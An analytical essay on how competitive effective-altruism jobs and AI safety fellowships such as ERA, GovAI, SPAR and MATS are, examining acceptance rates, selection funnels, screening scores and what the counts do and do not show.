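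People who looked like a good fit often declined to apply when the staff member approached them, so they do not appear in the data. Some well-connected people refused to pass the advertisement on because they thought the product managers they knew were very unlikely to want the job. The commenter suspected that pay might be part of the reason, which would fit Behar's 2019 account of low pay deterring experienced candidates. According to the staff member, the Centre's applicants were impressive for their age, and many of the students among them went to prestigious universities.

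Another participant suggested that jobs at the Centre were very hard to get, even for people with impressive résumés, and that the Centre also had trouble attracting people with certain qualities, such as experience in the same role. The staff member objected that inexperienced people have a hard time getting hired anywhere and that the Centre was probably more open to them than most employers.

The reply is consistent with the proposal. An employer can be open to beginners because few experienced people apply, but with only one post it must still reject 51 of 52 applicants. The first commenter suggested that if young members of the movement fail to get these jobs because they lack experience, advising them to apply straight away may be a mistake, and they might do better to build their careers elsewhere first.

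### What advertising does to the count

The Centre's later product manager round drew 113 applicants, up from 52 in the first. The staff member explained that the advertisement had reached some job boards outside the movement. The hiring bar had hardly changed, the staff member said, and the person hired in the first round would have been a top candidate in the second. If each round ended in one hire, the acceptance rate would still have fallen from 1.9% to 0.9%, which could be mistaken for a doubling in selectivity.

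In a round for a single post, the hire rate is one divided by the number of applicants, or zero if the employer hires nobody. The employer's standards affect whether it fills the post, but not the rate if it does. The Centre would have matched the technology companies' 4% if it had attracted 25 applicants instead of 52. It could have done that by advertising less, and still have hired the same person.

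The 2019 copyeditor round suggests that extra applicants are often unsuitable. The person who ran it attributed the large number partly to having advertised the post too widely and asked for too little experience. Measuring the acceptance rate from a later stage avoids some of this problem because most of the clearly unsuitable applicants will be gone by then, which is why the Centre's staff preferred to count from the people operations interview. But the employer has already rejected many plausible candidates before that interview, so the figure leaves out much of the selection it is supposed to measure.

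The Centre did a lot of outreach for its main roles and much less for its expressions of interest, yet it received almost the same number of applications for each. Of the applications for the main roles, 48% passed the first screening, compared with 21% of the expressions of interest. Outreach may have brought in better applicants without bringing in more of them. The difference could also be because the Centre set a higher bar for expressions of interest, or because it had tried to make them as easy as possible to submit.

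Timing probably affects the counts too. A reader who had expected more than 54 applications per role noted that many of the vacancies had been open at the same time. The reader guessed that each role might have received between 60 and 100 applications if the Centre had advertised them in two or three batches, presumably because people would have applied for one role in each batch. The acceptance rate could then have fallen by almost half, even with the same number of people and jobs.

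A larger pool sometimes contains more people whom the employer wants. Charity Entrepreneurship could not fill all its places for future charity founders in 2019, but in 2020 it received more than ten times as many applications for the same number of places. Its acceptance rate fell from 11.7% to less than 1%, according to *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*. The organisation would not lower its standard to fill a place, and it now expected more applicants to meet that standard than it had seed grants for.

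## Acceptance rates of AI safety fellowships, from ERA in 2023 to 2026

AI safety fellowships now attract far more applications than Rethink Priorities or the Centre for Effective Altruism reported for any job between 2020 and 2022. A fellowship takes a new group every few months, whereas an employer hires for particular work and closes the vacancy once it is filled. The number of fellowship places depends largely on how many mentors the program can find and how much it can spend on stipends, housing and staff. If a funder pays for twice as many places, the acceptance rate can double even if no new jobs are created.

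Most fellowships are short. ERA (2026) advertises a paid ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, and LASR Labs offers 13 weeks in London with £15,000 for living costs. Fellows at the AI company Anthropic stay for four months. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lasts five months and takes place at a research centre in Berkeley.

Many people take these places to get a job afterwards. LASR Labs says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and Constellation says over 80% of Astra's first cohort now have full-time AI safety roles. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, gives a lower figure of about 60% in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), but it counts only people who are in a longer-term AI governance role a year after the fellowship, and leaves out those who moved into other parts of AI safety.

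More than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows went on to work there full-time, a rate close to that of Open Philanthropy's three-month trial in 2018, when four of 12 people got jobs. So a fellowship can work as a long trial for the organisation that runs it. It also gives fellows research to show other employers, and over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their time there.

### ERA's 2023 round

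ERA, then short for the Existential Risk Alliance, described its selection process in *Hiring Retrospective: ERA Fellowship 2023*. At the time, its summer fellowship covered AI and several other threats to humanity's survival. Each fellow did an independent research project with help from an ERA research manager and an outside expert.

ERA received 631 applications from 556 people in 22 days. More than half of the applications arrived within three days of the deadline, so a count taken partway through a round, like the one Open Philanthropy's staff gave in October 2023, may be well under half the final total.

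ERA interviewed 80 applicants and accepted 31 of them (39%), or 4.9% of all applications and 5.6% of all people who applied. The last two rates are close because at most 75 people applied in more than one cause area. The 5.6% covers only ERA, so it counts rejected applicants as unsuccessful even if they found a place or a job elsewhere. ERA doesn't say how many people turned down an offer, but it mentions that some applicants had competing offers, so the offer rate may have been higher than the acceptance rate.

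Competition probably varied by cause area, but ERA published only the applications for each area and not the number of fellows. It had originally expected to take three or four people per area, which would have produced these rates:

| Cause area | Applications | Rate with three or four places |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | 167 | 1.8–2.4% |
| Technical AI safety | 127 | 2.4–3.1% |
| Climate | 100 | 3.0–4.0% |
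| Biosecurity | 96 | 3.1–4.2% |
| Miscellaneous and meta | 86 | 3.5–4.7% |
| Nuclear | 51 | 5.9–7.8% |

(The areas add up to 627, four short of ERA's total.) Under that plan, nuclear risk applicants would have had, on average, about three times the chance of AI governance applicants. In the end, ERA divided the places according to its judgment of the quality of applications in each area. It admitted that this was subjective, since scores in different areas weren't comparable.

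ERA ranked candidates within each area roughly by a weighted average, giving the written application a weight of five and the interview a weight of three. Suppose one candidate scores 80 on the application and 60 in the interview, while another scores 70 and 80. The first gets (5 × 80 + 3 × 60)/8 = 72.5 and the second gets 73.75, so the second candidate's better interview slightly outweighs their weaker application.

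The two scores were somewhat positively correlated, but interviews changed the order of the candidates considerably, which ERA took as a reason to keep interviewing. A commenter on the retrospective objected that the interview might be unnecessary, because removing low scorers first lowers the measured correlation, as may have happened in the Effective Altruism Foundation's 2018 round. But ERA had to choose among the 80 people it interviewed, and the two scores often ranked them differently. ERA reports no comparison of either score with how well the fellows later did, so it is unclear which score predicted performance better.

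ERA planned for about 20 fellows, but it received so many excellent applications that it added remote places for people it couldn't host, and accepted 31. With 20 places, it would have accepted 3.2% of the same applications instead of 4.9%. The original plan would therefore have excluded about 11 people whom ERA judged good enough. An employer with one vacancy can seldom add a place for the runner-up, however good that person is.

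ERA rejected several applicants because it considered them overqualified, and several others because they were under 18 and would have been legally difficult to hire.

Personal connections and effective-altruist community sources brought in the most applications. Each source's share of ERA's fellows was close to its share of applications. Open Philanthropy's 2018 figures did not show whether people from existing networks did better than strangers. ERA's figures suggest that any advantage was small, but with only 31 fellows divided among several sources, even a fairly large difference could go unnoticed.

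ERA asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on the form, but the 17 fellows who answered a survey spent an average of 6.8 hours, and one spent 20. ERA acknowledged its mistake in setting an unrealistic limit. Rejected applicants may have spent less time, since the survey covered only people who got in.

### Rates at other fellowships

Few other fellowships publish both how many applications they receive and how many places they offer. The table leaves out MATS, whose acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a comment on *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

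| Programme | Period | Applications | Places | Application-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | Summer 2023 | 631, from 556 people | 31 | 4.9% |
| GovAI | 2023 | 670 | 24 | 3.6% |
| GovAI | 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.4% |
| GovAI | 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 0.5% |
| SPAR | One round in 2026 | 6,000 | Well over 500 expected | Above 8% |

The first two GovAI rows come from GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The report describes 36 fellows as a 50% increase, which implies 24 places in 2023. For 2025, GovAI's director gives 74 fellows instead of 81, which would lower the rate from 0.45% to 0.41%.

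GovAI's denominators are also uncertain. It called the 9,700 "applicants" in one report and treated them as applications in the next. It runs several cohorts a year, so someone who applied twice may count twice. GovAI also reports applications by calendar year, but fellows who started in January 2025 must have applied before 2025, so the fellows and applications in one row may belong partly to different rounds.

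Even so, the change between 2023 and 2024 is far too large for these problems to explain. Applications rose more than 14-fold while places rose by half. GovAI attributed the increase to growing interest in the field and noticed more mid- and late-career professionals among the applicants. It didn't say how much of the increase came from wider advertising or an easier form.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is much easier to get into, but it runs online, and SPAR says its projects usually take 5 to 20 hours a week. A commenter on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) objected to grouping it with ERA, and distinguished part-time unpaid programmes from full-time paid ones.

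SPAR received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, according to Kairos (2026), which runs the programme. Kairos thought the number of good applications had grown, but more slowly than the number of low-quality ones. This could make the overall acceptance rate fall faster than a good applicant's chances. Suppose a programme gives all 300 of its places to good applicants, who submit 600 of the 2,400 applications in one round and 900 of the 6,000 in the next. The acceptance rate falls by 60%, from 12.5% to 5%, but a good applicant's chance of getting in falls by only a third, from 50% to 33%.

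Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship in London, publishes an acceptance rate but not the number of applications. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* estimated a base rate of 3.5% for an upcoming round, depending on how many people applied. In the comments, a Pivotal staff member guessed that rates across AI safety programmes had stayed about the same for two years because places had increased along with interest. Pivotal had grown from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. GovAI's acceptance rate rose slightly from 2024 to 2025, which fits this guess, but it had fallen by about nine-tenths the year before.

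Anthropic, LASR Labs and Constellation publicise what their alumni did next, but not how many people applied. Anthropic planned a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, and its programme has had more than 200 since early 2025. We can't tell whether its acceptance rate has risen or fallen, because applications may have grown faster than the number of fellows.

ERA's *About the Fellowship* says that about the top 20% of candidates for the winter 2027 round will get a first interview. A second interview follows, so this doesn't give an acceptance rate either. One successful applicant to the winter 2026 round believed that about 1% had received offers. That figure is second-hand, but if it is right, ERA had become about five times as selective as in 2023.

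### One applicant, seven programmes

That applicant, who writes under the name yeedrag, described applying to seven programmes in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025).

| Programme | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 9 | Offer, after an initial rejection |
| MATS | 22 | Rejection after a work test |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, summer internship | 3 | Still waiting |
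| MARS, a mostly online mentorship programme | 4 | Rejection in the second round |
| Astra | 15.5 | Offer, accepted |
| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |
| LASR Labs | 4 | Withdrew before the final interview |

The hours add up to 61, and would have come to 63 if Astra hadn't accepted the score from a two-hour coding test taken for MATS. Astra also reused the MATS references, so the two programmes evidently expected to share applicants.

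Adding up the figures for these seven programmes would count yeedrag seven times among applications and three times among offers, although yeedrag couldn't have attended both Astra and ERA in person that winter. Adding the programmes' acceptance rates therefore doesn't give a person's chance of getting a place in at least one of them.

Even the combined totals of two programmes leave a wide range for the share of people who get a place. If each programme takes 50 of its 1,000 applicants and nobody takes two places, the share is 5% if no one applied to both and 10% if everyone did. None of the programmes in the table of rates publishes how many of its applicants also applied to the others. ERA's count of 556 people removes duplicates only within its own round.

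Reapplying creates the same problem over time, since someone rejected in spring and accepted that autumn adds two applications and one place to the year's totals.

We also can't treat applications to different programmes as independent. If all seven had accepted 5% of applicants at random, someone who applied to all of them would have had about a 0.4% chance of three or more offers. People with several offers may be more likely to write about them, but programmes probably also select for similar qualities and so compete for some of the same people. A commenter on Pivotal's post suspected that a minority of applicants each have a substantial chance of acceptance, while most have almost none.

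Pivotal's post also helps explain why people apply so widely. Its staff built a calculator in which the expected value of an application is roughly:

P × (stipend and benefits + intangible value − value of the alternative) + value of information − cost of applying

P is the applicant's chance of success. In one example, an undergraduate has a 2% chance. The fellowship is worth £7,500 in money and £8,000 in experience and impact, and the alternative is worth £3,000. The application takes four hours, valued at £20 an hour, and Pivotal adds £10 for what the applicant learns. The result is 0.02 × £12,500 + £10 − £80, or £180, so applying is worthwhile. Without the £8,000, which the applicant can only guess, the result is £20.

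An early-career professional with a 10% chance of acceptance and a £16,000 alternative does worse. If they value the experience at £10,000 and spend three hours applying, at £60 an hour, they have an expected loss of £20.

The model treats each application separately. Pivotal acknowledged that an application is worth less to someone who is likely to get a better offer elsewhere, since they can accept only one. The commenter added that many people would otherwise use the time to apply somewhere else, not as free time, and that they might do better to apply where the odds are higher. Pivotal has an interest in attracting applicants, but it included a case in which people shouldn't apply.

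### What happens to rejected applicants

ERA passed some of its 2023 candidates on to other programmes, including MATS, but doesn't say how many or whether any of them got in. It gave feedback to 19 of the 23 people who asked. More may have wanted it, because a staff member recalled that ERA told only rejected interviewees they could ask. ERA's rejection email, which was full of links to other opportunities, went to some applicants' spam folders, so they thought ERA had never replied. Some of the employers that applicants record as never replying may have had the same problem.

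A rejection can also result from an administrative mistake. SPAR first told yeedrag that every project had rejected them. The two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag then got in touch, surprised by the rejection. There had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and yeedrag got a place after speaking to Kairos.

Even when selectors make no mistakes, the applicants they accept and reject may differ very little. SPAR tells applicants that this can happen because mentors often have more strong candidates than places. A programme has a reason to say this to people it has just rejected, but ERA's 11 extra fellows are evidence that it can be true.

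*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* collected rejection letters from about 20 organisations and used Claude to look for common features. Almost all the letters encouraged people to reapply, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, which runs introductory courses. The author thought this advice was little use to people who had already taken the courses or had applied for the wrong kind of work. Many organisations sent everyone the same letter, including those who had narrowly missed a place. ML4Good, which runs training camps, had seven versions, including one that put near misses on a waiting list and another that invited overqualified applicants to teach.

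The author proposed that programmes refer applicants they had narrowly rejected directly to one another, but doubted that programmes would trust each other's judgement or have time to make referrals. Applicants also tailor their answers to each fellowship, which makes it hard to tell where else they would fit.

The letters don't show what people did after receiving them, which is needed to judge the fellowships' high employment rates. People good enough to win a place might have found work without it. The best comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed out. Kairos had an AI agent search for former participants in its programmes, checked the results by hand, and identified about 80 who now work full-time at core AI safety organisations. It could run the same search for applicants it narrowly rejected.

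Kairos is also testing Talent Commons, a shared database of programme participants and job applicants, with several organisations in the United States. It is mainly meant to help employers find candidates, and it might later support a single application for several research programmes. People can see their own records and opt out. If enough programmes join, the database could also make it possible to count how many different people apply to them.

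## How the MATS fellowship selected its 2026 fellows

Of these fellowships, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) has the most detailed public record of how it chooses people. It divides its fellows into "streams", each with one or more mentors and a shared research agenda. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the summer 2026 fellowship, or cohort 10.0, was the largest up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors planned.

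Most of the figures come from an analysis that MATS (2026) prepared in May to help plan its autumn round. The analysis has no named author and isn't on the main MATS website, but it uses private application records and mentors' evaluations. It credits some steps to "Sanyu", presumably Sanyu Rajakumar, the program manager who runs the application process (MATS, *Sanyu Rajakumar*). An AI system probably did part of the work, since the notes on method mention a CLAUDE.md file, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. The commentary sometimes contradicts the tables next to it, in which case the tables are more reliable.

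### From application to offer

Until 2025, each stream reviewed its own applicants. MATS added a partial central review for winter 2026, and in summer 2026 it reviewed all applicants centrally before the streams chose fellows.

Applicants first filled in a general form about their background, motivation and the research tracks that interested them. MATS had shortened the form, and most people finished it in one to two hours. A language model then screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard.

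In the second stage, language models scored the remaining applicants' materials against a set of rubrics. For the empirical track, which was by far the most popular, the formula was:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering made up 50% of the technical mark, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS multiplied the research mark by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams. For example, an applicant with 4 for research and 3 for everything else would score 3.5 if their research was directly relevant and 2.7 if it was distantly related. MATS collected references at this stage and gave many applicants a coding test.

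Applicants who advanced applied to specific streams. Some streams held interviews or set their own work tests, including a five-hour task for the "megastream", a large group of mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere. Each stream then ranked the applicants it wanted. MATS made offers to those near the top and put the other ranked applicants on a waiting list.

### How many people reached each stage

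The first six rows below come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, and the last comes from its *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants | Share of previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the stream stage | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| At least one stream tested, interviewed or ranked them | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
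| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |
| Accepted | 108 | 4.9% | 85.7% |

The offer rate was therefore 5.7%, and 4.9% of applicants had accepted a place by the time of the analysis. Both rates count people rather than applications, because MATS had removed seven duplicates. The final number of fellows may have been higher, since 63 people were on the waiting list.

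The third row is uncertain because another part of the analysis gives a count of 1,059 people at the stream stage, which would be 48% of applicants, with no explanation for the difference. On either count, the central score removed more people than the first screen did.

Among the 108 who accepted, 40 joined their first-choice stream and another 26 joined their second or third choice.

MATS also broke the funnel down by track:

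| Track ticked | Applied | Reached the stream stage | Ranked | Offers | Offer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

The rows add up to 3,465 applicants and 186 offers, far above the real totals, because people could tick several tracks. Someone who ticked both empirical and theory and got an offer from an empirical stream counts as a success in both rows. The 36 theory offers therefore went to people who ticked theory, some of whom may have joined other kinds of streams.

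Splitting applicants by whether they ticked empirical avoids the overlap. Mentors ranked 42 of the 520 people who did not tick it (8.1%), almost the same share as for empirical applicants (8.7%). But only 19 of those 42 got offers (45%), compared with 107 of the 147 ranked empirical applicants (73%). Mentors apparently wanted a similar share of both groups, but places were scarcer for the people they wanted outside empirical research.

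### What predicted a mentor's ranking

Of the marks that made up the central score, the mark for research skills best predicted whether a stream would rank an applicant. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* reports that marks for machine-learning engineering didn't help predict rankings in a sample of 480 empirical applicants, 65 of whom were ranked. Weights fitted to the data predicted rankings only slightly better than the original weights, and the margins of error overlapped.

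MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation (49 of 250) and 7.2% of everyone else. The difference could reflect the referee's influence or the experience an applicant needs to get such a referee.

Applicants also put the risks from AI in order, and MATS scored how closely each applicant's order matched a reference list. Streams ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth by this score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. The score may measure understanding of the field, but it could also favor applicants who agree with MATS.

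Some streams used a test of "research taste", in which applicants judged a fictional research scenario. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took it. Streams ranked 26 of the 55 in the top grade (47%) and six of the 50 in the lowest (12%). MATS flagged another 24 for misusing AI tools, but streams still ranked three of them. The flagged applicants averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top group's 64.4, so without the flag they would have looked like some of the best candidates.

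MATS tested how well the central score predicted rankings by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant had scored higher than a randomly chosen unranked one. A score with no predictive value would give 50%. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports 82% for all 1,683 empirical applicants, but this is partly because the score helped determine who reached the streams, and most low scorers never did. Among the 791 who did apply to streams, the figure was 68%, so the score and the streams' rankings still often disagreed.

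Some of that disagreement probably arose because streams needed different skills. Interpretability streams, which study the inner workings of AI models, favoured mathematics and research skills, while streams on controlling AI systems favoured software engineering and soft skills (MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*). Judging everyone by a single score can easily exclude someone who would have suited a particular stream.

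MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* nevertheless recommends a stricter cut, concluding that applicants with the lowest scores at the stream stage had almost no chance and that MATS could drop the bottom 30–40% without losing anyone with a real chance. Its table contradicts this. Streams ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 7% of the next and 30% of the third, compared with 38% of the highest tenth. Dropping the bottom 30% would have removed 32 of the 130 ranked applicants in that sample of 575.

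### People who got past a low score

MATS advanced some applicants to the streams even though their central scores were too low. This gives some evidence about false negatives, and Open Philanthropy had no such evidence for its 2018 round.

MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 14 people who advanced because they scored in the top 10% on a coding test. Streams ranked five of them (36%), compared with 19% of all empirical applicants at that stage. Another 118 people advanced because a language model had recommended them for particular streams, and 13 of them (11%) were ranked.

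Twenty-three applicants had trained with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who runs his own selection process alongside the main one. Eight of the 14 who failed the central score were ranked (57%), as were five of the nine who passed (56%), so passing made almost no difference to whether they were ranked. Nanda, who had already seen them work, may have ranked some of them himself. He may have known about abilities that the score missed, or simply preferred people he knew.

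No stream ranked any of the other 892 empirical applicants who failed the central score. Almost none of them got a chance to show a stream what they could do, so the lack of rankings isn't evidence that they were unsuitable.

In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant accepted for autumn 2026 describes applying to nine streams, being rejected by eight and getting into OpenAI's. The applicant had no machine-learning experience on their résumé and scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, apparently among the lower results. They thought an essay had got them the interview. The process took 35 to 40 hours, more than half spent on answers for the nine streams.

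### Returning applicants

About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. Streams ranked 86 of the 567 returning applicants (15.2%) and 102 of the 1,633 first-timers (6.2%), according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*.

According to the commentary, this gap came mostly from the early stages and narrowed substantially once applicants reached the streams. Among empirical applicants at the stream stage, 72 of 278 returning applicants (25.9%) and 75 of 513 first-timers (14.6%) were ranked. The ratio between the two rates was about 1.8, down from about 2.4 in the full pool, but the difference was 11 percentage points, up from nine.

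Repeat applicants may have improved since their last attempt or learned how to write a better application. Those who came close the first time may also be more likely to try again. The data show that a rejection from MATS is often not final, but they can't separate these explanations, because MATS asked only whether someone had applied before, not when or how far they got.

### Whether the scores pick good researchers

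A stream's ranking is a mentor's opinion of the applicants before they begin the work. Someone can be good at getting selected without being good at research, and MATS had no evaluations of the summer 2026 fellows when it wrote the analysis.

The megastream's five-hour work test was the closest thing to an outside check on the central score. Among the 87 people who completed it, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.05, with a margin of error from −0.17 to 0.26 (MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*). All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, which tends to hide any correlation.

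In the three cohorts before summer 2026, the coding test predicted fairly well who got in, but its correlations with mentors' later evaluations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, for 57, 70 and 71 fellows respectively. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* treats this as strong evidence against using the test, but the evidence is weaker than that because mentors evaluated only the people who got in. Fellows admitted despite poor coding results presumably had other strengths, so the test could predict performance among all applicants and still show no correlation among fellows.

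The coding test, combined with other application information such as education and reviewers' marks, accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' evaluations in those cohorts. Each sample had only 55 to 67 people, and a model with several variables fits a small sample better than it predicts new cases. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that fine distinctions among the best applicants are largely guesswork.

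### Applications and acceptance rates since 2022

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of everyone who entered the first stage. MATS staff put the rate at about 7% for people who completed every stage. The counts of completed applications below come from MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*.

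| Cohort | Applications | Places or offers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | not given | not given | 33% |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 completed | not given | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 completed | 77 fellows | 8.8% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 completed | not given | about 7% of completed, 4.3% of all |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 completed | at least 117 offers | at least 9.0% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 people, all first-stage | 126 offers, 108 accepted | 5.7% offered, 4.9% accepted |

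MATS describes its applicant pool as having roughly doubled or more since winter 2024–25, but much of the apparent jump in the table for 2026 may come from a change in what counts as a completed application. The 2026 total includes everyone who submitted the short general form. If the 1,454 applications for summer 2025 are the ones used to calculate the 7% figure, then about 2,400 people entered the first stage that year (1,454 × 7/4.3). MATS would then have had slightly fewer applicants in summer 2026 than a year earlier, and its acceptance rate would have risen from 4.3% to 4.9%.

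MATS's acceptance rate clearly fell a lot after 2022, but there is no good evidence that it was still falling in 2026. MATS now tells prospective applicants that it accepts about 4–7% of those who apply.

### What limits the number of places

For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to be MATS mentors. They asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS planned to take 80. Twelve advisers rated the applicants, and MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least seven out of ten, plus some between five and seven to broaden the range of research. It set these thresholds partly according to how many fellows it wanted. MATS accepted every mentor applicant in 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026.

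Although MATS is not simply short of researchers willing to supervise, it may be short of ones it considers good enough when it needs them. In winter 2024–25 it tried to add mentors and fellows beyond its first selection, but was less successful than it had hoped and ended up with 77 fellows. Three streams also dropped out before or during the summer 2026 round.

Money also limits the size of the cohort, because MATS depends on philanthropic funding and must raise more to admit more fellows. Each summer 2026 fellow could receive a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. For 120 fellows, that comes to $3.24 million before housing, meals, travel and staff. MATS says that over 80% of fellows receive an extension of six to 12 months, for which the autumn 2026 terms are $7,680 a month plus up to $8,000 a month for computing. An extension could cost between about $94,000 and $188,000 per fellow,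 several times as much as the initial fellowship.

MATS probably had enough acceptable applicants to fill a considerably larger cohort in summer 2026, though this may not be true of every stream. Streams ranked 189 people, 50% more than the 126 who got offers, and the analysis treats those on the waiting list as having passed the mentors' bar. The figures don't show how many more people the streams would have ranked if they had expected to have room for them.

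### A "talent-constrained" problem with a waiting list

In its announcement for summer 2026, MATS called reducing the risks from AI one of the world's most urgent and "talent-constrained" problems. It then made offers to fewer than 6% of applicants.

The field can be short of trained researchers even when MATS has many applicants, if MATS has too few places to train them. MATS seems to mean this when it describes its purpose as solving a "talent pipeline bottleneck". Its applicants are mostly people who want to become AI safety researchers, so their number is a poor measure of how many experienced researchers employers can find. About 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 now work in AI safety or security, although some might have found this work without MATS.

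But the label doesn't describe MATS's own position well. Mentors had already said yes to the 63 people on the waiting list, but there were no places for them. More money or more approved mentors would have increased the size of the cohort more than another thousand applicants would have. A fellowship's rejections can't show whether employers in the wider field are short of people.

In 2026, MATS expanded from two fellowships a year to three, with the first autumn cohort starting on 28 September, and added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found new organisations. The third cohort could help applicants a lot without changing the published acceptance rate. Suppose the same 2,000 people apply to every cohort, and each cohort takes 120. Each cohort's acceptance rate is 6%, but adding a third cohort raises the share of people who get a place during the year from about 12% to 18%.

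## Employers' evidence of hard-to-fill roles and the dispute of 2025

In mid-2025 another job-seeker reopened the argument about whether the movement was short of people. Siobhan Ball, who had already worked at an EA organisation, had applied for about 25 jobs since January. In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* she wrote that each had attracted hundreds of candidates. She added in the comments that most had drawn between 300 and 400, and that one, at Open Philanthropy, had drawn more than 1,200. The jobs covered several causes, and some were at small, newly founded organisations.

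Ball concluded that the supply of committed people far exceeded demand. She asked why employers still ran months-long searches with custom work tests when they probably already knew someone who could do the job. She also worried that people who felt misled, and not just outcompeted, would stop taking the movement seriously. But she accepted that some subfields might have real bottlenecks, and asked for data.

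Other applicants said Ball's account matched their own experience. One, who had three PhDs and had co-founded the movement's Belgian branch, had applied for almost 50 positions at 30 organisations in two years without success. Several employers and recruiters disagreed with Ball, and some gave figures to support their view.

### How many of the applicants are serious

Bella, a staff member at 80,000 Hours, had run five hiring rounds there, which drew 110, 91, 137, 112 and 107 applicants, an average of 111. She thought the organisation's record was about 500, for a recent round to hire career advisers, but wasn't sure. Neither she nor Ball said how many people each round hired, so the last column of this table is calculated as if each hired one.

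| Round | Applicants | Hire rate if one person was hired |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy job | more than 1,200 | under 0.1% |
| 80,000 Hours adviser round | about 500 | 0.2% |
| Most of the jobs Ball applied for | 300–400 | 0.25–0.33% |
| Five 80,000 Hours rounds | 91–137 | 0.7–1.1% |

One of the movement's best-known employers therefore received about a third as many applications per round as Ball reported for a typical job. The roles may have been different, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's applications had already doubled when it advertised more widely. Ball also often got no reply when she asked employers for their numbers, so it isn't clear where all of her figures came from.

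Bella doubted that every employer had so many applicants. The 80,000 Hours job board listed 715 jobs, and she guessed that 5,000 to 10,000 people considered themselves effective altruists. For each job to get 300 applicants from the movement, those people would have to send 214,500 applications, an average of 21 to 43 each. Ball had sent about that many, but most members weren't looking for work. Ball replied that she was counting all applicants, many of whom had probably come through the movement's career advertising. She asked whether any paid job on the board got very few applications. Bella couldn't say, because the employers held that data.

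Another commenter told Ball not to put much weight on the counts. The commenter was sure that more than 800 of the 1,200 applications to Open Philanthropy were worthless, because people paste the same text into every form or use services that apply for them. The commenter gave no evidence and didn't claim to have seen the applications. If the figure is right, fewer than 400 serious candidates remained, which Ball thought was still plenty, and the hire rate for a single post would be above 0.25%.

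Employers' screening figures vary too much to show what share of applications is usually worthless. Rethink Priorities considered three-quarters of its 2021 operations applicants qualified on paper, whereas the Centre for Effective Altruism's first screening rejected about half of the applicants for its main roles. In 2026 the first automated screen at MATS removed only about one applicant in ten. A first screen also rejects people who made a real effort but lack the right background.

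There is better evidence that the share of low-quality candidates is growing. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 employers about its job board for its *Half-year update* on the second half of 2025, and found that the board was sending them more low-quality candidates than in 2024. The employers were as satisfied with the board as before, giving it a median score of eight out of ten. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 21% of the top candidates. An increase in applications since 2024 therefore probably overstates the increase in competition that a good candidate faces, but the update gives no estimate of how much.

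### Jobs that employers advertise twice

Ball accused Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work in animal protection, of "scarcity-baiting" after it published a post about skills that employers supposedly couldn't find. She and two other job seekers she knew in the field each had at least one of those skills and had worked for EA organisations.

A member of the organisation's staff answered with data on reposting. Animal Advocacy Careers had published about 3,000 jobs from 2021 to 2024 and classed about 380 as high-impact. Employers had reposted 18% of the high-impact jobs, compared with 2.5% of the rest. If the 3,000 includes the 380, employers reposted about 68 high-impact jobs and 66 others. A sevenfold difference in samples of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

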